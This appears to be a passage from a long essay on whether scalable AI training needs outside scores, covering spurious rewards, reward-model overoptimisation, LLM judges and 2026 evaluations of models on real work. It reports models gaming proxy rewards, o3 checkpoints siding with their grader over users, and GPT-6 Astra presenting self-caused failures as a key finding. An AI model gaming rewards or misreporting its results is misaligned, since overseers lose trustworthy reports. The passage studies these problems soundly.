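R<sub>0</sub> is the starting accuracy, A the ceiling, and C the compute. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, has a ceiling of 60 percent and a B of 2, and reaches 40 percent after 1,000 hours. It will reach 52 percent after 2,000 hours and 57.6 percent after 4,000, but further training will never take it past 60 percent.

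Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run, and it closely forecast the results up to 100,000 hours. The ceilings of such curves, however, depended on the training method, even though the methods learned from the same problems with the same kind of check. In one early comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent, although the change mattered less after other improvements. A larger model, also without a better checker, needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to pass the final accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters.

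Khatri and colleagues name the bitter lesson as one of their principles, because some methods that look best in small experiments do worse when compute grows. Their results fit Sutton's advice to prefer methods that scale. The results also limit how much Ord's estimates can predict, since each ceiling is specific to a model, method and set of problems, all of which developers can change.

Evidence from 2026 is similarly mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then nearly doubled the compute to test their forecasts. When all the training problems were mathematical, accuracy stayed close to a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of compute added roughly the same gain. When they added programming problems, accuracy began to level off. Meta had reported straight-line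 gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model in April 2026.

Cheng and colleagues also measured whether training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. On a task called BoxNet, where success was rare at first, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. On the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy on a single attempt also rose, but the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell, because training had made the model's usual solutions more reliable but had lost some rare ones that worked.

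Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in a set of attempts fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Some of these strategies may be new, but 16 attempts are too few to rule out that the original model could use them. Cheng and colleagues proved that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies is enough to raise or lower coverage. These results suggest that training with a checker teaches a model which of its strategies work, and that most of those strategies come from pretraining.

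Some checks also take a lot of compute. When a model proposes ways to build better language models, testing a proposal means training a model with it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) notes that running such an experiment for every reward limits scaling. Its method instead uses a second model's prediction of the gain as the reward, and recalibrates that model with selected real experiments. This takes less compute, but the reward now comes from a learned judge, which the proposing model might learn to exploit.

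### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is an unusually clear example of a problem whose answer is easy to check but hard to find. The mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller posed it in 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If it is never zero, nearby points stay distinct. The conjecture held that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, no two points anywhere land in the same place, and another polynomial map reverses the first.

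On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a short social media post, which Monash Lens quotes in the title of its report, *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

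$$\begin{aligned} F_1 &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ F_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{aligned}$$

The map has determinant −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A patient student could confirm this by hand, and Ramos and colleagues proved it in the proof checker Isabelle in an entry dated the same day as the announcement.

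Finding the map by brute force would have been hopeless. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, by the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), gives a formula for the number of coefficients, besides the constant, that the determinant of a map of this degree can have. There are 1,329, and all of them must be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the whole map has 360. Trying only −1, 0 and 1 for each would mean testing about 10<sup>172</sup> maps, far more than Shannon's 10<sup>120</sup> chess games. That search would still miss this map, because some of its coefficients are larger.

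Mathematicians later worked out the map's hidden structure. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic has three linear factors. It can therefore be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, which is why three points can land in the same place. Tao still describes parts of the construction as a miracle.

A test for counterexamples had existed since 1939, and computers had been able to run it in moments for decades, so the lack of a score can't explain why nobody found a counterexample sooner. The difference was that the candidates now came from a model that had learned from a great deal of human mathematics. This one success can't show how much of Fable's ability came from that learning and how much came from training with checkable rewards. A person also still chose the question.

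The same test applies in two dimensions, where the conjecture was still open when Tao wrote. If the conjecture is true in two dimensions, every counterexample a model proposes will fail the test, but these failures won't show that the search should stop.

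## Reasoning models trained without any outside score

In 2025 several teams used reinforcement learning to train models without an answer key, software test or person to supply the reward. The reward was computed from the model's own answers or assigned at random, and some models still got better at mathematics. If such gains are genuine and keep growing with compute, general methods can do without a score for outcomes, and the stronger versions of the claim that the bitter lesson depends on one are false.

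### Three substitutes for a checker

The best-known substitute for an outside score is agreement among the model's own answers. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question many times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Attempts that end in that answer earn a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If 30 of 64 attempts end in 12 and no other answer is as common, the model trains towards 12, whether or not 12 is right. The method relies on right answers agreeing with one another more often than wrong ones do.

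Other methods reward confidence. A language model is confident when a few of the possible next tokens get most of the probability. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested four such rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* The simplest is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a solution. These methods assume that a model is more confident in its right solutions than in its wrong ones.

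Random rewards carry no information about the attempts. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 or 0 by simulated coin toss. Training then subtracts the group's average reward, as it does with real rewards, so some attempts become more likely and others less likely, regardless of what they contain.

### Gains from wrong and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these substitutes with a real answer key. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4 percent before this training.

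| Reward | What earns a point | Gain after 300 steps (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a common answer that is known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting anything in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

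Assigning rewards by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. When every attempt earned 0, the model did not change, as expected from the mathematics.

The result depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the substitute rewards, including the reward for wrong answers. But Meta's Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed the same or got worse with the random, wrong-answer and format rewards. OLMo2 improved much only when it was rewarded for correct answers. *TTRL*'s method similarly worked on Qwen models but often failed on others.

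### Habits from pretraining

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model writing code more often. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict its output. Of the solutions with code, 60.9 percent were correct, compared with 28 percent of those without. Training with the substitute rewards raised the share containing code to about 90 percent or more.

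Prompting produced a similar effect without any training. When Qwen had to begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 21.6 points, because that model had no useful coding habit to bring out. By contrast, when Qwen was trained with correct rewards, it used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words.

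Shao and colleagues pointed to a limit in the training procedure to explain why random rewards can strengthen a good habit. The limit stops a token's probability from rising by more than, say, 20 percent in one round. A token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. For a token at 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit never restricts it. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already writes. Without the limit, random rewards gave no reliable gain, although scores in single runs sometimes rose or fell by chance.

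Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this effect is too small to guide learning, and reported that random rewards improved Llama models too. They argue that random rewards do little harm to a strong model because it makes few wrong attempts that could be rewarded by mistake.

### Test questions in the training data

Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, and Llama 3.1 did so in 3.8 percent. Neither model could do this for any question on a test published after Qwen's release.

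Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. The original results suggest something similar. On the 2024 AIME competition, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 questions, written after the models' training data ended, the random, wrong-answer and other substitute rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

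Some of the gain also came from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format lowered the Qwen model's score before training, and that much of the apparent improvement only brought it back to what it could score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model said to reason better should at least outscore the original model with ordinary prompting. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues themselves warned that large gains on Qwen models do not necessarily reflect improved capability.

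Memorised questions can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They took two versions of OLMo2, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one that had read about 0.1 percent more text, from a mixture chosen for quality and relevance to tasks like these. Both then trained on the same solutions, rewarded by the same coin tosses. When the later version had written the solutions, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Since the rewarded solutions were the same, the difference had to come from what each version had already learned. This is also evidence that Chen and colleagues' account is incomplete.

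The runs varied widely. When the earlier version had written the solutions, the later version's best run out of 16 reached 80 percent, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. A coin toss can't show which run to keep. Finding that out takes problems with known answers, so the 80 percent result depends on an outside score.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that the dispute is still open because the experiments used different prompts, limits and models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) may reconcile some of their results. It reports that random rewards can help when a model trains on a narrow set of questions and already gives the right answers a high probability, but that they damage a model trained on a broad set.

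### Drawing out an ability or adding one

These explanations all assume that the model already had the ability before training. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2 to 50 percent per attempt. The original model would almost certainly have solved the problem within 500 attempts, so training has made an existing ability more reliable. Training adds a new ability if the model can then solve problems that the original would not have solved in any practical number of attempts.

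Even when rewards are correct, researchers disagree about whether training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes both positions. Yue and colleagues found that training often improves a model's success within a few attempts without widening the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. Others report that longer training, or tasks that require combining skills, can produce solutions that extensive sampling of the original model does not find.

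Training length may explain part of the disagreement. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run mostly taught the model to format its answers properly. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy rose from 30 to 40.8 percent under a lenient grading scheme that largely ignores formatting.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the model can do before training. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, training can make them more common. If it can do each step but never combines them, it has to learn to do so. If it lacks some of the steps, it has to learn those first. A substitute reward seems best suited to the first case, where the model already produces good solutions.

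### When self-made rewards stop working

Majority voting has a built-in tendency to reinforce itself. If a share p of the attempts gives the most common answer, and a round of training multiplies the odds of that answer by k, the new share is

$$p' = \frac{k\,p}{k\,p + (1-p)}$$

With k = 2, a share of 40 percent grows to 57, then 73, then 84 percent. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a common answer's share grows exactly as fast whether the answer is right or wrong. He and colleagues proved that the most common answer's share approaches 100 percent as long as the same answer stays the most common. Researchers use the term "sharpening" for this concentration on answers that a model already favours.

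They then trained a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as using an answer key, or slightly better. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which is overoptimisation. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. Spending more compute on extra votes per question shortened the useful part of training. With 32 attempts per question the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while with eight or fewer it lasted the whole first pass.

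Rewards based on the model's confidence failed in different ways. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities taught the model to write very short answers, because each added token lowers the product. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for 10 tokens and about 0.00003 for 100. Rewards that averaged confidence over the tokens encouraged the model to repeat itself.

Training on 128 problems or fewer did not cause a collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. Accuracy on other tests improved even when He and colleagues trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong. They suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. Self-made rewards are therefore useful for adapting a model to a small set of questions, but they offer no obvious way to use a thousand times more compute.

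One of their results is harder to explain as sharpening. On the 30 AIME questions from 2024, a majority vote over 1,024 attempts by the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8 percent of the time. After the model trained on its own majority votes on those questions, its single attempts were right 68.1 percent of the time. If training had only made the model give its most common original answers more often, accuracy should have stopped near 50.8 percent. But the questions are a poor test of new ability, since Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20 percent of them word for word.

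### Real rewards compared with sharpening

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It uses the same training procedure twice and changes only the reward, which goes either to correct answers or to solutions to which the original model assigned high probability.

A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters initially scored 58.3 percent on MATH-500. Sharpening raised its score to a peak of 63.5 percent, but the score had fallen to 19.6 percent by the end of training. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it to 66.9 percent without a collapse. The sharpening reward rose throughout training, so the problem was the objective rather than the optimisation. The most probable solutions tend to be short, and the collapse disappeared when Mittal and colleagues fixed the length of the solutions during training.

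Training with correct rewards did not beat the alternatives in every comparison. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial solutions as the model writes, scored 69.2 percent on MATH-500 without any training. But on harder competition problems, with a newer model, beam search did worse than ordinary sampling, and training on correct answers did best. Sharpening can therefore match training with a real reward, but only when the model's most probable answers are usually right.

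### When every attempt earns zero

A model that never succeeds learns nothing from even a perfect checker. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a puzzle in which ten paths, each ten points long, lead out from a centre and the model has to find the path that ends at a given point. A small Qwen model never solved it, so every attempt scored zero.

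Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on the hard puzzles, as did three methods meant for such cases, which reward useful intermediate steps or encourage more varied attempts. The model learned to solve the hard puzzles with the ordinary method and the same kind of reward after an equal number of easier puzzles, with five paths of five points, were mixed in.

The easier puzzles helped only if solving them required the right skill. A model trained on puzzles with only two paths learned to look at two and stop, and one trained on paths only two points long learned to look up the answer without searching. But a model trained only on the five-by-five puzzles solved about 65 percent of the ten-by-ten ones. This is good evidence that exact rewards can build an ability that was out of reach, if someone or something supplies problems of suitable difficulty.

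### Whether an outside score is necessary

These experiments show that a general method can improve a model without an outside score during this stage of training. They have not produced improvement that continues as compute grows, which the bitter lesson requires. The evidence comes mostly from small models and mathematics, where self-made rewards seem to only bring out ability the model already has.

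Defenders of the compute-and-data reading can reply that the limit lies in the model, not the reward. Training OLMo2 on a little more well-chosen text made the same random rewards far more effective. If better pretraining keeps expanding what a model can nearly do, weak rewards may be enough to bring out those abilities, and researchers would not need to build a checker for every subject.

Those who think scoring is essential reply that pretraining has a score too, which is how well the model predicts the next word in texts it did not write. That score comes from outside the model, though it doesn't measure outcomes. When a model trains only on its own judgments, nothing corrects its consistent mistakes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that some such errors generally can't even be identified without external supervision.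 For long training runs, this seems the stronger argument, because the collapses occurred under every reward setting that He and colleagues ran for long enough.

It is not always clear whether a score comes from inside or outside the model. He and colleagues trained models on puzzles that involve combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and had each model check its own solutions step by step. A model that had already learned to follow instructions improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent. In models without that preparation, the self-checking became less accurate for a while as they began to exploit it, then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising throughout. The models marked their own solutions, but the rules of arithmetic determined whether the marks were correct.

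## Work that only people or other models can judge

A computer can check whether a sum reaches its target, but it has no similar rule for deciding whether a summary is useful or a research plan deserves a year of someone's time. People can judge such work, but too slowly to score every attempt in a large training run. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge the rest. Its scores are automatic and take little compute. If they also stay accurate under heavy optimisation, general methods could win in fields that have never had an automatic check.

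### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, which is easier than giving consistent marks out of ten. The reward model is typically a language model with a different last layer. It reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r, instead of probabilities for the next token. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the difference between two such numbers into the probability that people will prefer answer A to answer B:

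$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts a 73 percent chance that the rater chose A. Training uses the same logarithmic loss as pretraining, which here is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Only differences between scores matter, so a reward model can rank two answers without showing whether either is good enough.

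Developers use the reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score is the reward. A reward model trained on one set of comparisons can score any number of new answers.

It is less clear that a reward model scores outcomes. It predicts which answer people would choose, and people may choose a wrong answer because it sounds more confident than the right one. The reward model also learns only from the kinds of answer that raters saw, while optimising a language model against it pushes the language model towards kinds that nobody has rated.

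### True quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of how much damage overoptimisation does. Researchers had often seen it, but to measure it properly they would have needed people to rate huge numbers of answers at every stage of training. The team, who worked at OpenAI, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels as ordinary reward models learn from human ones. The team then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

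The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. To describe the curve, they measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for an unchanged model and grows as its mix of answers departs from the original. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

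This gives 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at the start, and β how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. Choosing the best of 10 answers then gives a gold score of 0.83, and the score reaches its maximum of 1 at about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, which take about 400 times as much compute as 150, the score falls to 0.66, lower than with 10.

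The team chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, before running the experiment with 60,000. The formula predicted the later results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to existing data.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus noise, both with bell-shaped distributions and the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true quality on average, so the noise slows progress but never reverses it. Since the gold score did fall, the proxies' errors were probably systematic, favouring certain kinds of answer that became more common as optimisation went on. A faulty test suite harms repeated sampling in a similar way.

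### What a larger reward model buys

Making the reward model larger helped. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant while β fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. According to the formula, the gold score peaks where d equals e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>, so a small fall in β can make the peak much higher and move it to a larger d. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from a d of 2.7 to 4.5.

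A manufactured score can therefore improve with compute, which supports the compute-and-data reading. But developers have to use compute to improve the score as well as to optimise against it. As long as β is above zero, the curve turns down somewhere, and a developer who enlarges only the training run will eventually pass that point.

More comparisons helped too. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. In the experiment, another network supplied the labels at almost no cost. In ordinary use people supply them, so the score depends on human input. Sutton's 2026 restatement says methods should not have to scale with that kind of input.

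Two other results are less intuitive. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but it did not exploit the reward model more severely. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common precaution, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

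The gold model was a simplified stand-in for human raters. Its scores were consistent, while human raters sometimes contradict themselves. It was also the same type of network as the proxies, so it may have made some of the same errors. A developer working with real preferences has no gold score to show when to stop optimizing against the proxy, and would have to pay people to rate more answers to find out.

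Researchers have found this rise and fall repeatedly since. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues found it in 2024 with methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The problem remains because the comparisons are still an incomplete record of what people want.

### Language models as judges

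A developer can ask a language model to read an answer and judge it, instead of using a network that produces only a number. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) discusses using a reasoning model as the judge in training on tasks without a checker. More compute could then improve the manufactured score, because a judge that thinks for longer might notice faults that a quick reading misses. This proposal depends on the assumption that skill at checkable problems makes a model a better judge of uncheckable ones.

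The study used a set-up much like Gao and colleagues'. One strong judge's scores stood in for true quality, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to imitate that judge. When language models trained against ordinary judges, which do not reason before scoring, the same pattern appeared again. Their scores from the training judge kept rising, while their scores from the strong judge began to fall.

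Developers already use reasoning judges alongside checkers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, and a reasoning model that judges answers to open-ended requests. The reward is that model's estimate of the chance that an answer beats a fixed reference answer. The developers also give no reward to answers with invented citations, overconfident claims or the wrong language. As with Deep Blue's position score, people have to notice each weakness before they can correct for it.

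*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model built for the languages of India, gives an unusually frank account of training against a judge. Its developers wanted to extend reinforcement learning to general helpfulness, so they trained a judge that writes out a verdict and then optimised their model against it. They got gains on some measures, along with several kinds of damage:

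- Where the earlier model had returned just the words that answered a question, the new one wrapped them in a sentence, typically adding 9 to 17 tokens.
- On tasks that crossed from one language to another, it sometimes lost the answer altogether.
- The length of its hidden reasoning drifted, because the judge never saw that part.

Mixing in problems with exact checks, 30 for every 70 judged prompts, did not fix this, and the developers left the judge-trained version out of their release. They had trained their judge on labels written by another model and had not compared its verdicts with the preferences of people who speak these languages, so a weak judge may have contributed to the failure as much as the method did.

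### Rubrics and critics

A rubric breaks a vague judgement into parts. A rubric for explaining a medical test might have one item for saying what the test measures and another for mentioning the risk of a false positive. Gunjal and colleagues proposed using rubrics as rewards in 2025. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of this method as a comparison. In that version, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a rubric for each prompt, and a judge model uses it to give the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

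This takes people out of the process entirely, so scoring is easy to scale but the scores are hard to trust. OpenAI's GPT-4o judges all five of the paper's benchmarks, which cover general chat, following instructions and creative writing. If the models that write the rubrics, apply them and grade the final test are all biased towards, say, long and well-organised answers, scores will rise at every stage whether or not readers like the result.

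Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, keep an outside check but use it sparingly. They start from the fact that a long answer can go wrong in many places. A biography contains dozens of factual claims, and a program has to handle an unlimited number of possible inputs. An answer is fully correct only if it passes every test, which is the same as saying that it passes the test it is most likely to fail:

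$$\text{every test passed} \iff \min_{c}\, R(c) = 1$$

R(c) is 1 if the answer passes test c and 0 otherwise. Checking the minimum would be enough, if anyone knew where it was. A second language model, the critic, learns to find it:

1. The first model writes a biography.
2. The critic picks one claim that it expects to be wrong.
3. An outside program checks that claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0. If it is right, the writer earns 1 and the critic 0.

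Both models then train on the results. As the writer stops making one kind of error, the critic has to learn to detect another. The scoring therefore changes as the writer learns to exploit it, which doesn't happen with a fixed reward model.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on biographies of 120 people and tested it on 50 others. The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies.

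| Training method | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct | Fact checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | none |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic with one claim at a time | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic matched exhaustive checking with less than a fifth of the checks, and its advantage was larger for eight sentences than for four. In programming, where the critic proposes an input that might break the code, the method beat two alternatives while using 9 percent of the training data.

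The comparison with the reward model is the most informative about whether the bitter lesson depends on scoring. Both methods scored whole biographies automatically, but the reward model removed about a quarter of the errors, while the method that looked facts up removed about three quarters. RLAC still needs outside checks, but it gets more out of each one. Checking a biography against Wikipedia can confirm a date of birth but not whether the biography is worth reading.

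### Models that side with their grader

When a checker is exact, a model can satisfy it only by doing the task well. A reward model or judge is sometimes wrong, and then it matters whether a model has learned to do the task or to get high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) presents a way to tell which of the two a model has learned.

A model told only that its grader prefers one way of writing a Python loop might start writing loops that way to get the reward, or because it infers that users prefer that style too. To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained the model on invented documents in which the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another, so it cannot satisfy both.

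They applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often. Because the team created the conflict deliberately, the result does not show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary training. It does suggest that more reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to look for ways to score well without doing what the score is meant to measure. Gao and colleagues' curves do not include this effect. Their larger language model exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one did, but neither had been through anything like o3's training.

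### How models do on loosely defined work

Instead of manufacturing a score, developers can train models mainly on work that computers can check and hope that the ability spreads to other work. By late 2026, several groups had measured how well models did on work that only people can grade.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement.

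No test suite would have caught failures like these. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one. However, Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable now usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step.

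In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Those benchmarks consist largely of tasks that are easy to grade, so the 17-point gap means that human graders were picking up something the benchmarks miss. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious defect in a judge.

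METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached about one hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

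METR also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

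In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how its staff use AI agents. The agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Those coding tasks are fairly easy to check, since one can test whether the software runs correctly and fast. So how well models do a task doesn't depend only on how easily it can be checked. Real codebases are large and poorly documented, and an agent may lack information that every employee has.

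Naam (2026) calculated a much larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and the same confusion affects it. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures imply, and 41 times as long as Google's. This is good evidence that benchmark results overstate what models can do in an office, but poor evidence of the reason, because messy work differs from a benchmark in many ways besides being hard to score.

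### Whether skill carries over to uncheckable tasks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview that models were already generalising substantially from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't. He was almost certain that this gave a reliable path to the hard-to-verify tasks, though most of his doubt about the long run concerned them. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a basic discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel.

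Patel replied that if Amodei believed that models generalise, he would not need to put so much weight on verification, since people become good both at things that give them clear feedback and at things that don't. Amodei answered that generalisation was why he was nearly sure. The bad case he could imagine was that models master everything checkable and much of that skill carries over, but they still can't do some of the tasks that can't be checked.

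Patel's comparison with people is not decisive, because people do get feedback on work that has no answer key. A novelist gets decades of feedback from editors, readers and her own reactions as a reader, all of which serve as slow and unreliable scores. Human ability at uncheckable work may show that people learn well from poor feedback, rather than that practice at checkable tasks is enough.

The 2026 measurements fit Amodei's intermediate case fairly well. Models have become very good at the parts of research where a score exists or someone has already fixed the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems and compared how much computing time their experiments needed to reach the same result. A separate program did all the coding, so the test isolated the choice of experiments. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert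 attempts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Each experiment moved a number up or down, and the model could learn from that as it went, even though designing experiments sounds like a matter of taste.

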